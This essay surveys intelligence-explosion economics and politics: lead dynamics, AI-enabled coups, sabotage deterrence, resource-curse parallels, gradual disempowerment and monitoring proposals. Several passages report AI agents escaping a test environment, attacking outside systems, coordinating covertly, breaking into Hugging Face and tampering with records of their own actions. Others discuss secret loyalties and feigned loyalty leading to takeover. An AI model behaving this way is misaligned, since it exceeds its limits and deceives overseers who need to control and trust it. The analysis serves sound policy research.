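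Because researchers partly duplicate one another's work, making progress ten times as fast takes about 21.5 times the effort. Ideas also get harder to find ten times as quickly, so effort must then keep growing by 40 per cent a year, ten times the usual rate. Over a decade, that growth multiplies effort by a further 29, bringing it to a little over 600 times its original level. This assumes that effort jumps 21.5-fold at the start. If it rises steadily instead, it must double about once a year, reaching about a thousand times its original level after ten years.

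MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to supply far more than that. In their conservative case, training runs have stopped growing and there is no software feedback loop, yet AI research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten-millionfold in a decade. In the model, this growth produces more than 300 years' worth of progress. They accept that slow experiments and scarce equipment would hold research back, but even if the requirement were ten times as high, AI would exceed it by a wide margin.

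The result is less secure if they have underestimated how much experiments matter. In a footnote that credits Philip Trammell, they model a case in which the growth rate of technology rises only with the logarithm of research effort, because more and more of the remaining work has to wait for experiments that run one after another. Ten million times as much effort then improves technology by 19.6 per cent a year, only somewhat more than the 15 per cent needed in this case. The calculation also leaves out the rising difficulty of finding ideas, and they concede that the case is no longer clear once this is included.

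If "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" is right that AI could bring a century of technological progress in a decade, a law that takes 18 months to pass would span 15 years of progress at the ordinary pace, and a four-year term of office would span 40. The paper illustrates this by compressing the century after 1925 into ten years. In that scenario, scientists test the first atomic bomb about 200 days after discovering nuclear fission. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision forced within 24 hours would have been very different and much riskier.

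If technology moved ten times as fast, people would still think at their normal speed. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to a century at normal speed in which everyone is awake for only 100 minutes a day. Official schedules would also stay the same length unless governments shortened them. In 2020, the US Food and Drug Administration's advisers met to consider the first COVID vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the agency has to give 15 days' public notice of such meetings. During the same wait in the compressed decade, technology would advance as much as it normally does in nearly ten months.

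### Decisions that cannot wait

One option is to postpone hard decisions until a trustworthy superintelligence can help with them. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some problems, such as nanotechnology, which they expect late in the process. Other problems may come too soon for this. A group could use moderately capable AI to seize control of a state before a superintelligence existed to help prevent it, and would then control the superintelligence too.

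Some opportunities to set policy also disappear early. States are setting the first norms for autonomous weapons now, and these may shape later rules. Treaties take years to negotiate, but an intelligence explosion lasting a year could begin and end within one term of office, so the people already in power would make most of the decisions. MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss how to prepare for this.

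Agreements to share power are possible only while nobody knows who will win. Two rival states might each prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's power and resources to a 20 per cent chance of having everything. Once one of them has won, it has no reason to share. Within a country, too, nearly everyone can support limits on power until it becomes clear who would benefit from removing them. But an early agreement would achieve little unless the loser could still enforce it after the other side had won.

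### What it costs to save time

Legislators may have more time than the growth curves suggest, because putting an invention to use usually takes longer than making it. New drugs have to go through trials, for example, and robots can't be produced in large numbers without factories. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for a lag of a few years between faster research and faster technological progress, though they think this would only postpone the decade of rapid progress. Software gives much less warning, since a company can use a new model internally as soon as it is ready. Outsiders may not know what the model is doing, and sometimes the developer doesn't either. The National Law Review describes an incident in which AI agents escaped from a test environment and attacked outside systems. Their developer noticed only after one of the targets had begun to track the attack. If legislators wait for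 a product to spread, they lose the chance to debate whether anyone should build it, and by then companies and customers will have reasons to defend it.

AI could also make government faster by summarising evidence, comparing drafts and reading thousands of public comments. Van Kersbergen and Vis (2022), in *Digitalization as a policy response to social acceleration*, describe the dilemma as a choice between weakening democracy to decide faster and keeping democracy but solving problems less effectively. They examine whether digital government in Denmark and the Netherlands could resolve it.

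Suppose that 12 of the law's 18 months go on such work and six on debate and voting. If AI does the first part ten times as fast, the law takes 7.2 months. On the hyperbolic path with 24 months left, capability then grows about 1.4-fold during that time instead of fourfold. With monthly doubling, it still grows nearly 150-fold. However fast the AI becomes, the law can't take less than six months unless legislators also shorten the debate. They would be under pressure to do so, because debate would now cause most of the delay. They would also have less time to check the summaries they relied on. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that an AI adviser might simply confirm what its user already believes.

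In an emergency, governments can act within days. British ministers introduced the Coronavirus Act on 19 March 2020, and it became law six days later, after passing all its stages in the House of Commons in one day. Social Europe's *The challenge of instant democracy* calls a slow response to a pandemic almost a crime, but warns that constant haste pushes parliaments and courts aside and leaves a few ministers to rule by decree. Emergency laws postpone much of the deliberation, which works only if a calmer period follows in which to correct mistakes. The Commons had to vote every six months on whether to keep the Act's temporary powers. If AI capability doubled every month, it would be 64 times as great by the first vote.

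## How growth turns a lead into power

How much a lead of a few months matters also depends on how fast capability grows. Suppose two AI projects follow the same growth path, but one started three months after the other. If growth is exponential, the ratio between their capabilities stays constant. With capability doubling every year, the leader is always 1.19 times as capable as the follower.

Under hyperbolic growth, the multiple by which the leader is ahead rises over time. Take A = 1/(T − t), which solves the basic growth equation with p = 2, and let T be the date of the leader's singularity. When the leader has τ months left, a follower three months behind has τ + 3, so the leader is ahead by a factor of 1 + 3/τ.

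| Months before the leader's singularity | Leader's capability as a multiple of the follower's | Leader's chance of winning one game, if capability worked like chess strength |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.25 | 56% |
| 3 | 2 | 67% |
| 1 | 4 | 80% |
| 0.25 (about a week) | 13 | 93% |

The follower still reaches every level exactly three months after the leader, but a project now improves far more in three months than it did before. Steady exponential growth can have the same effect if it is fast enough. With monthly doubling, a three-month lead always puts the leader ahead by a factor of eight, which the hyperbola reaches only in its last two weeks.

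Ord expects self-improvement to widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind, making a winner-takes-all outcome more likely. But the leader's proportional advantage stops growing once rounds of improvement reach their minimum length and growth is exponential again. In the earlier example, where the rounds shrink from a year to a month, a three-month lead puts the leader about 5 per cent ahead at first and 73 per cent ahead once they last a month. If both projects eventually approach the same ceiling, the follower catches up, though the leader may have used its advantage by then.

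### What a multiple of capability is worth

The table's last column uses the model behind chess ratings, in which the odds of winning equal the ratio of the players' strengths. A project four times as strong as its rival would lose one contest in five. Nobody knows whether AI capability turns into victories at this rate, and the rate probably varies with the type of contest. In hacking, a small lead may be enough to win, because an attacker needs to find only one flaw before the defender repairs it.

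Even a very large lead may achieve little against nuclear weapons. In "From AGI to Superintelligence", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner notes that the hydrogen bomb multiplied explosive power a thousandfold only seven years after Hiroshima. The Soviet Union still had only atomic bombs then, but they were enough to make a war extremely destructive, at least for America's allies in Europe. Aschenbrenner nevertheless expects superintelligence to give its owner a decisive military advantage.

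*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two levels of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could, for example, destroy a rival's power grid and water systems by cyberattack, but the rival could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. To overpower a nuclear state, it would need a "strategic monopoly", which would let it prevent that retaliation as well, perhaps by locating every submarine and mobile launcher or by shooting down every missile.

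The leader's advantage depends on computing power as well as time. AI labour is software efficiency multiplied by computing power, so a follower three months behind but with four times as many chips would match the leader's AI labour even one month before the leader's singularity. The extra chips would also speed up the follower's research, so it probably would not have fallen three months behind.

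### Bostrom's single winner

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that one project's chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage over all the others depends on how long the takeoff lasts compared with the gap between projects. If rivals are months apart and the takeoff lasts days, the first project finishes before the second begins. If the takeoff lasts decades, many projects go through it at the same time. For takeoffs of intermediate length, Bostrom thought either outcome was possible.

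A winner could use its advantage to stop everyone else from catching up. The result would be what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton could be a democratic world government, or a dictator or AI system that ruled the world. The winner might also choose not to use its advantage. The United States did not conquer the world when it was the only nuclear power, from 1945 to 1949. Bostrom thought that caution, internal disagreement and doubts about success hold human organisations back, and that a superintelligent AI might have fewer reasons for restraint.

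A takeoff lasting days now looks very unlikely. Davidson and colleagues' paper on three types of intelligence explosion notes that a takeoff lasts months even under very aggressive assumptions. The gap between leading developers may be at least as long, which leaves Bostrom's question open. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) cites an estimated 40 per cent chance that, in the first four months after AI takes over AI research, better software alone would bring three years' worth of progress at recent rates. In that case, projects four months apart would differ about as much as ChatGPT and GPT-2, a 2019 model that could barely write coherent text.

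### Yudkowsky against Hanson

Yudkowsky and Hanson debated the same question in 2008 on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky expected one project to pull ahead of all the others. He thought intelligence depends largely on a few deep insights into design. His main example was the human brain, which evolved from an ape's through what he considered fairly small changes, yet gave one species control of the planet. A project with the right design could keep improving its system without buying anything from outside. Its rivals could not easily use its improvements, because their systems would work differently.

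Hanson expected growth to spread across an economy because he thought a capable system needs more small improvements and pieces of knowledge than any single team can produce. Firms buy tools from one another, hire one another's staff and copy what works. Britain industrialised first and gained a great deal of power, but other countries soon had the same machines. Hanson saw no reason why a firm whose tools improved other tools could keep the gains to itself.

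The record of imitation so far supports Hanson. According to figures in *AI-Enabled Coups*, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance falls to about a third each year. A group with a third of the leader's computing power can therefore match a given model about a year later, and a group with a tenth about two years later. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the best open models, whose files anyone can download, were 5 to 22 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the test. In 2025, using a different measure, it put the average lag at about three months.

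These lags are measured between released models, but developers use their models internally for months before releasing them. Davidson and colleagues expect these delays before release to grow as models become more dangerous. Most of the progress in a fast explosion could happen during such a delay. Followers also benefit today from published papers and from researchers who change jobs, but ideas that AI systems find inside one company might not spread in either of these ways.

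A rival could close the software gap at once by stealing the leader's model files. Hendrycks and colleagues think a single unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most AI companies. But a rival with a quarter of the leader's chips could still run only a quarter as much AI labour, so theft most helps rivals that already have large data centres.

Trade and supply chains limit a leader only if it needs what others produce. In an explosion driven by software alone, power would belong to whoever already owned the chips and the algorithms, possibly a single company. If progress also required better chips, chipmakers and their suppliers in several countries would have some power too. If it required more factories, mining, construction and energy firms would also have some. At the recent pace, it takes about a year to make as many AI chips as already exist.

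Yudkowsky's prediction therefore fits a software explosion best, and Hanson's fits one that needs industry. The two kinds of explosion could also happen in turn. Davidson and colleagues describe a scenario in which software improves about a thousandfold and then slows until hardware catches up. Rivals could use the pause to copy the leader, while the leader could use it to buy more chips, sabotage competitors or lobby for restrictions on them.

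### Seizing a state without soldiers

The people who control a leading project could also use it against their own government. Until now, every ruler has needed other people's cooperation. In 1973, President Nixon ordered the firing of the prosecutor investigating him, and the attorney general and his deputy both refused. A third official obeyed, but the refusals caused an uproar, and Nixon resigned ten months later. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson and colleagues argue that AI workers could remove this check in three ways.

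AI systems could be openly loyal to one leader. A president could insist, as commander-in-chief, that military robots follow his orders, and the designers might never settle what the robots should do when an order is illegal. AI systems could also have secret loyalties. The head of an AI company could replace its researchers with AI systems and tell those systems to build a hidden loyalty into their successors. Each generation would pass the loyalty on to the next, and the army could eventually buy a system that has it.

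The third is exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, weapons design or political strategy. This danger grows directly with a project's lead. If outside auditors have much weaker AI than the developer, they may be unable to detect a secret loyalty in its systems. If the best system comes from a single supplier, much of the army may share the same flaws, and one hacker could exploit them all at once. A group with such a lead might even build weapons in secret, because it would not need human engineers, who could warn the authorities.

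A coup doesn't require control of the whole army. Sixty soldiers overthrew the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Small groups succeed when other forces don't intervene. In mature democracies, coups are rare because soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. A plotter who had hacked an automated army could switch off the units that might have intervened.

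A company might also outgrow the state without breaking any law. Suppose it produces 1 per cent of national output and grows by 30 per cent a year while the rest of the economy grows by 3 per cent. It would produce half of national output after about 20 years. If its output doubled every year, it would reach half in about seven years. A complicated antitrust case can last for much of that time.

These arguments depend on AI that surpasses the best human experts, and the first two ways also require armies or governments to adopt it widely. Building robots that could fully replace soldiers would require large technical advances. Davidson and colleagues make no claim about how many leaders would attempt a coup, and they think safeguards could make the risk very low.

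A plotter would also have to trust the AI. If the systems only pretended to be loyal, they could help with the coup and then take power themselves. A commenter on the forum version of *AI-enabled coups* thinks this would probably be easy, because a plotter cannot readily use people to keep the AI under control. This risk might deter a careful plotter, but it would not deter one who overestimated the AI's loyalty.

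### Why a rival might strike first

States that expect an explosion could come into conflict before anyone has superintelligence. As a rough illustration, suppose the chances in the table are the chances of winning a war, and each side's losses from fighting equal a fifth of everything at stake. Twelve months before the leader's singularity, the follower has a 44 per cent chance of winning, so its expected gain from war is 24 per cent of the stakes. With one month left, its chance is 20 per cent and its expected gain is zero, so the leader can dictate terms. A follower that foresees this has a reason to fight early. Under steady exponential growth, its chances would stay the same, so it would gain nothing by hurrying. Both sides would do better to share power peacefully, but the follower could not enforce such a deal once the leader was four times as strong.

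A rival might also fear that the leader would lose control of its AI. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state would see its survival at risk in either case. They point out that Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States attacked neither country, and both became nuclear powers. A reason to strike first therefore doesn't make war inevitable.

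### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of attack will keep the peace. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers avoid attacking because each could destroy the other in return. Under MAIM, any state that tried to gain a strategic monopoly would have to expect its rivals to disable the project before it was finished. The rivals could choose from a ladder of increasingly severe measures:

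- spying on developers' messages, devices and buildings;
- secretly degrading training runs or making chips fail more often;
- openly attacking data centres or their power supply by computer;
- bombing data centres or power plants;
- threatening targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues believe this is already the situation, because large data centres are easy to find and hard to defend. Building one underground could take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and spies and hackers could still get in. They therefore criticise plans for an American government project like the one Aschenbrenner expects. Satellites would reveal it, and Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that China would wait for it to succeed.

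*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also considers deterrence by sabotage a possible default. It adds that threats alone might restrain states, or that states might carry out attacks and climb the escalation ladder. To prevent attacks and escalation, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make the ladder public, build data centres far from cities, and accept inspections so that rivals can distinguish a dangerous project from an ordinary chatbot service. They also want states to agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences in 1972.

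The nuclear comparison is weakest on the question of when to act. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI improves by degrees, and no single step marks the start of a bid for monopoly. A leader could advance in steps that each seemed too small to justify an attack. If its rivals set a low threshold for attacking, they would end up attacking ordinary research, but if they set a high one, they might act too late.

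A rival's progress would be hardest to detect in a software explosion, when one project could also pull ahead fastest. Satellites can show a new data centre but not a better algorithm running in an old one. Hendrycks and colleagues reject voluntary pauses partly because states could not verify them, yet deterrence also requires states to know what their rivals are doing. They answer that states can begin by spying, and that the threat of sabotage would then give rivals a reason to accept inspections.

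Sabotage might also gain very little time. Suppose an attack stops the leader for three months when it is one month from its singularity. The follower catches up in that time, so both are then one month away. To prevent an explosion, the two states would have to keep disabling each other's projects and those of any third country that joined the race.

Nuclear deterrence works because each side can still retaliate after a first strike. A project far ahead in hacking might be able to protect its own data centres while disabling its rival's, so both sides remain vulnerable only while the lead is small. Bombing a nuclear power's data centre could also start the war that deterrence is meant to prevent. A government that doubted its rival would take that risk might go ahead with its project anyway.

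### Shortening the lead

The formula for the lead contains two quantities, the gap between the projects and the time left, and a government could try to change either. Slowing both projects equally would give the government more time to respond, but would not reduce the multiple by which the leader is ahead. If both progressed at half speed, the three-month gap would become six months, and the leader would be just as far ahead when it reached any given level of capability. To reduce the multiple, a government would have to slow the leader more than the follower or give the follower some of the leader's technology.

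Sharing the best models with several companies and public bodies would make a coup harder, but it would also give foreign spies more places to steal them from. Strict secrecy would protect the models from theft but leave fewer people in control of them. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest spreading data centres and the main parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries. No single government would then control everything a leading project needed, but each country would depend on the others to keep supplying it.

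## What citizens can demand when growth no longer needs their work

Citizens could lose their hold on a government even if nobody seized power. States need taxes, goods, officials and soldiers, and until now people have had to supply them. Charles I of England ruled without a parliament for eleven years, but in 1640 he needed money to fight the Scots and had to call one. People who supply something can threaten to withhold it, which gives them bargaining power. The argument that AI would end this power has five steps:

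1. Rulers depend on the work and cooperation of many people.
2. People can therefore demand things in return, such as schools, fair courts and the vote.
3. AI and robots take over the work, including that of officials, police and soldiers.
4. Rulers can then refuse demands at little cost to themselves.
5. Rights and services that are costly to rulers disappear or survive only on paper.

In the economic models, the same automation that drives growth eventually pushes down wages, so output could be rising fastest when people have the least leverage from withholding their work. *Extreme power concentration*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treats the automation of labour as the main cause of this loss of leverage. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* adds that better surveillance would strengthen governments further. The first two steps of the argument are about the past, so we can check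 them against history.

### Why rulers shared power

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued in 2000 that European elites extended the vote because they feared revolution. A promise of higher public spending would not have been enough, since the elites could have broken it once the threat had passed, while the vote gave poorer people a lasting say.

Suppose a revolt has a one in four chance of happening and would cost the elite 40 per cent of its income. The expected loss is 10 per cent, so a reform that prevents the revolt at a cost of 8 per cent is worth making. If machines keep the factories running, a revolt might cost only 10 per cent. If surveillance also halves the chance of a revolt, the expected loss falls to 1.25 per cent, and the elite has no financial reason to make the reform.

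Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico (2004) explained British reform without relying on a threat of revolt. Politicians could win over a small electorate with favours, but a larger one required public goods such as clean water, which much of the elite also wanted. In New Zealand, parliament gave women the vote in 1893 after a petition campaign, without a threat of revolution. Citizens' bargaining power was therefore only one cause of democracy, and losing it would not necessarily undo reforms that had other causes. But an elite with its own water, clinics and guards would also have less interest in public goods.

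### States that live from oil

Oil offers a partial test, because a government can earn a great deal from it with few workers and little taxation. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025), a series of essays, bases its argument on a comparison between oil and AI. A government that relies on oil revenue has less reason to pay for schools, since a more productive population would add little to its income. Drago and Laine expect revenue from AI to have the same effect.

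Michael Ross (2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil were less democratic. But oil countries may differ from others in ways unrelated to oil. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) therefore followed individual countries over much longer periods and found that greater dependence on oil and minerals did not make them more authoritarian. Jørgen Andersen and Ross (2014) replied that oil began to hold back democracy only after the 1970s, when governments took over profits that had mostly gone to foreign companies. If so, the effect depends on who collects the money. A state might become independent of its citizens if it taxed AI companies heavily, but if it failed to tax them, it might be unable to pay for much.

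Governments with similar oil income have also treated their people very differently. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned just over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who made the comparison, argue that rulers share oil money when they fear revolt. Oman's sultan had faced a long rebellion in Dhofar province.

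Existing institutions matter as well. Drago and Laine cite a finding that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but countries with fairly strong democracies did not. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil, and its public fund now holds over $300,000 per citizen.

On this evidence, AI revenue would be least dangerous where courts, parties and the press already work well. However, every oil state has needed people for its army and civil service, so none shows what happens when a government doesn't need people for either. Drago and Laine doubt that fear of revolt would protect people as it did in Oman, because rulers with advanced AI could detect and defeat almost any uprising. On the other hand, AI might bring in less easy money than oil, since competitors can copy a model.

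### Carvalho's worst case

The Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho takes the argument furthest in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), a discussion paper on what he calls a tail risk, an unlikely but catastrophic outcome.

Carvalho starts from the mutual dependence of owners and workers. Feudal lords needed stewards, blacksmiths and peasants, and industrial employers had reason to support public schools and health care. With capable AI and robots, owners would need hardly anyone. He imagines a family that converts its car factory to make robots, which then grow its food and do its housework. Because the family no longer sells cars or hires staff, the state has no transactions to tax, and the family loses everyday contact with the rest of society. In this scenario, measured output could even shrink, and there is no explosive growth of the kind economists have modelled.

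He also expects people to protest less. He cites research which found that local governments in China responded to unrest by buying facial-recognition systems, and that these purchases helped suppress it. Entertaining virtual worlds might distract many of the people surveillance did not deter.

Governments would lose income tax just as more people needed support. To replace it, they would have to negotiate taxes with AI companies, which would gain influence over how the money was spent. Parliament gained power over English kings in much the same way.

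Carvalho considers the fate of indigenous societies under colonial rule the closest precedent. Colonial governments took land and children, and suppressed rituals, hunting and traditional political institutions. Communities lost skills and role models, which made it hard either to continue their old way of life or to join the new economy. He thinks AI could set off a similar decline. If a coding system improves from beating half of its human competitors to beating 85 per cent, fewer students have reason to learn to code. The next generation of coders is then weaker, and the same system might beat 95 per cent of them without improving.

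The comparison is strongest for places where settlers wanted land more than labour, because the inhabitants there had little to bargain with. It is weaker as a forecast, because outsiders imposed colonial rule by force on people who had no vote in it, whereas citizens of a democracy would begin with votes, property and courts.

Carvalho wants competition authorities to limit economic control as well as protect consumers. One person can, for example, use chains of 51 per cent stakes to control companies worth $300 billion while being entitled to only 30 per cent of their profits. He also proposes choosing some legislators and minor officials by lot, as ancient Athens did. He wants democracies outside the United States to build their own AI systems.

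Competition policy and national AI systems would make it harder for one company or country to dominate, but they would not restore workers' bargaining power, which in Carvalho's own account disappears no matter how many AI companies there are. Choosing legislators by lot would give ordinary people a direct part in making laws, but it would help only if officials and owners still obeyed them.

### Gradual disempowerment

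Carvalho's elite keeps control of its machines. *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025), a position paper for a machine learning conference, argues that humanity as a whole could lose control without anyone seizing it, as machines gradually become the more competitive choice for labour, decisions, art and even companionship. The argument does not require a sudden jump in AI's abilities or a coordinated plan by AI systems.

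A firm that lets AI choose its investments may outperform one that waits for human managers to decide. As wages become a smaller part of total income, firms also have less reason to produce what ordinary people want.

In culture, AI creates more of what people read and watch. Until now, a culture could survive only if it kept its people productive enough. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which otherwise criticizes that paper, accepts that this limit would disappear once AI did the work, so harmful ideas could spread more freely.

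AI could draft government rules, decide benefit claims and direct the police. Government might become more efficient while citizens played a smaller and smaller part in it. Changes in government, the economy and daily life would speed each other up. Rich firms run by AI could pay for lobbying and media, and people used to relying on AI might see no reason to object when the state relied on it too.

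*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that these paths still depend on misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals people did not intend, and finds them much less worrying than AI that actively seeks power. Whether the objection holds depends on whose goals an aligned AI serves. An AI aligned with a company would pursue the company's interests, even if the company no longer needed people. Owners and ministers could refuse to hand over decisions to AI, since they would be giving up their own power. But competition could push firms to hand them over anyway, unless a law bound all of them.

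### Elections that decide little

Under gradual disempowerment, humans could lose their agency while political institutions carried on. Roman consuls took office almost every year for more than five centuries after Augustus took control of the state. British monarchs still approve every law, but none has refused since 1708. A guest interviewed by Robert Wiblin draws a parallel with kings, who could seem to own everything and still end up as figureheads with little room for manoeuvre. Citizens might likewise remain sovereign in law but approve whatever others had prepared.

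Suppose two parties alternate in government, but both rely on the same AI systems to write the budget. After some years, neither has staff who could write an alternative. A minister who rejects the draft risks a financial crisis that nobody in the ministry knows how to manage. The votes are honest and every law passes properly, yet the choice of party makes little difference.

A small elite could produce the same result on purpose. Zershaaneh Qureshi, introducing another interview, describes a future in which laws, elections and strikes still exist but cannot check the people who control very capable AI. This would look similar to gradual disempowerment, but citizens could try to remove the elite. Under gradual disempowerment, they would first have to rebuild the ability to govern without AI systems.

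### Income, votes and scarce work

People without jobs might still have an income from shares or public payments, and fast growth would make public payments cheap relative to output. If output grew by 30 per cent a year and payments kept the same purchasing power, a universal income that cost 20 per cent of output at the start would cost about 1.5 per cent after ten years, so an elite would need to be only slightly generous to fund it.

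Wiblin's guest agrees that keeping people alive would be cheap, but doubts that their property would be safe. They would be a small group who neither produced anything nor made decisions, in an economy perhaps thousands of times as large as today's. They could therefore be comfortable but have no way to object if someone reduced their income.

Pensioners show that votes can protect people who no longer work. Poverty among older Americans fell from 30 to 13 per cent between 1967 and 2000, and a study that Carvalho cites attributes the whole decline to higher Social Security benefits. He considers the pension system unsustainable but thinks no government could dismantle it. But pensioners have allies among workers who expect to grow old, and their governments still need those workers.

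*Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* raises the same problem for institutions, arguing that the "protective belt" of civil society, the rule of law and established parties does not operate independently of who holds power. A court can order a government to pay a pension, but the order takes effect only if officials or AI systems obey the court rather than the ruler.

Some human work may also remain scarce. In the weak-link models, the tasks machines still cannot do limit all output, so the people who do them could stop much of the economy by going on strike. Hollywood writers won limits on the use of AI in 2023, when studios still needed them to write scripts. But only some workers would have this leverage, and they may use it only for themselves.

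Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for treating people as onlookers. He uses "social singularity" to mean a break in society caused by the expectation of a technological singularity, before any arrives. He expects conflict between those whose living depends on AI companies and those who have lost work or independence. Many of the workers now under threat are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier generations were. He also expects countries to diverge, with the European Union perhaps absorbing the shock better than the United States because it protects workers more strongly.

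His argument makes a quiet, uniform decline seem less likely, but it does not show that resistance would succeed. He cites the Luddites, who broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812, and the farm workers who destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, yet he accepts that the direct impact of such revolts was often short-lived. Workers have the most leverage while employers still need them, so if they wait for mass unemployment before resisting, they may be too late.

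AI might represent people better than politicians do. Each citizen could have an AI agent that read every bill and negotiated on the citizen's behalf. *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* argues that the agents of people who were already powerful and acted recklessly would outcompete the others, unless a government or a coalition of AI systems banned such competition. A commenter is more optimistic about AI representatives, partly because future technology might let people leave a society that disempowered them and move to space colonies. An agent could explain a bad law to anyone who stayed, but it would need some power to block the law.

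### Evidence that could decide between these views

Drago and Laine suggest watching where states get their money. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil supplies about 30 per cent in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. If AI companies came to supply shares similar to oil's, the bargaining-power argument implies that spending on schools and health would fall, especially in countries with weak courts and parties. If spending held up even in those countries, something other than bargaining power would have to be protecting people.

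Researchers could also compare strikes and protests by workers in automated jobs with those by workers whom employers still need. If the first group won as many concessions as the second, economic leverage would matter less than the argument requires.

Researchers could test whether elections still decided anything by checking if policy changed when a different party won. They could also count how often officials overruled AI systems, though a low number would prove little by itself, because the systems might be right. A better test would be to order officials to run a department without its AI for a month and see whether they could.

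A general decline in democracy would not by itself confirm the argument, because democracy began declining well before AI could replace many workers. Just over a quarter of humanity lives in democracies, down from almost half in 2016, according to an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute.

If democracy survived the early stages, that would not refute the argument either. Dorrell, in *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?*, considers growth of 30 per cent a year combined with double-digit unemployment. At 15 per cent unemployment, most people who wanted jobs would still have them and could strike.

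## Proposals to monitor, slow or cap the growth

Workers can slow the economy by striking only while it still depends on their labor. Most proposals for dealing with rapid AI progress would have governments act earlier, and on the growth itself. Some would have governments only measure how fast the improvement loop is running. Others would have them limit its speed or its inputs, mainly computing power.

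*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, published in September 2026, covers proposals to monitor, slow and cap the growth. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer. According to Infocom, Clark, Pachocki and Horvitz signed in a personal capacity, so the paper does not commit their companies.

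### The September 2026 paper

The paper focuses on an explosion driven by software alone. It estimates that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. On one set of research tasks, models produced an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million allowing for a tenfold error either way. Leading companies now employ thousands. The calculation assumes that an expert-level AI system would cost no more to run than today's systems.

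Central estimates of the research return r in three areas of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else held research back, AI progress would reach ten times today's pace within about a year and a half.

Hinton, Bengio and their co-authors see three main risks. The first is that threats could develop faster than society can respond. In computer security, attack and defence might both speed up, but a biological virus spreads by itself, whereas people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each patient. The second is loss of control. As people do less of the research, they lose the knowledge they need to spot mistakes, and a system with the wrong goals could corrupt its successors. The paper gives the example of roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work on security tests in isolation. Instead, they coordinated through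 a makeshift message board, broke into the company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of their own actions. The third risk is that a modest lead could become overwhelming power, both between states and within them.

The paper claims only that such an explosion is possible. In two of the three research areas, the 90 per cent interval for r extends below 1. There are no data on which research tasks will remain hard to automate, and no direct evidence of how much long training runs would slow the loop. Economists have tested the equations only against growth of a few per cent a year. AI might also become superhuman at mathematics or hacking long before it becomes superhuman in general, which would leave more time to respond. The 22 authors think that automation has not yet passed the point at which an explosion would begin, but that the newest systems are probably approaching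 it.

They still want governments to prepare now, because an explosion would move faster than ordinary lawmaking. Their priorities are to monitor automated research, develop ways to steer and constrain an explosion, and prepare society to adapt. Preparation includes emergency plans for mass unemployment, international crises and loss of control, as well as better medical defences against biological attacks.

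### Finding out how fast the loop is running

Companies could largely automate their research before anyone outside noticed. The September paper suggests requiring them to report what share of research contributions comes from AI, how fast their algorithms are improving, and how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI researchers. The spending figures would help settle the dispute about bottlenecks by replacing the assumptions Whitfill and Wu had to make about research compute.

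Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 measures and warn that no single one is enough. For example, a company might let AI make more of its important research decisions, which would be harmless if the decisions were good but much more worrying if staff were also finding more defects in AI-produced work. The measures should also show whether AI is speeding up safety research as much as research on new capabilities. Some figures are commercially sensitive, so governments could collect them confidentially and publish only industry totals.

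Ord would also monitor generation times, especially for pretraining and for later training on problems with checkable answers. If these times stopped falling, a government would have some evidence that the acceleration was about to level off. However, he warns that when a process is close to the threshold for a singularity, measurements of AI are too noisy to show what will happen.

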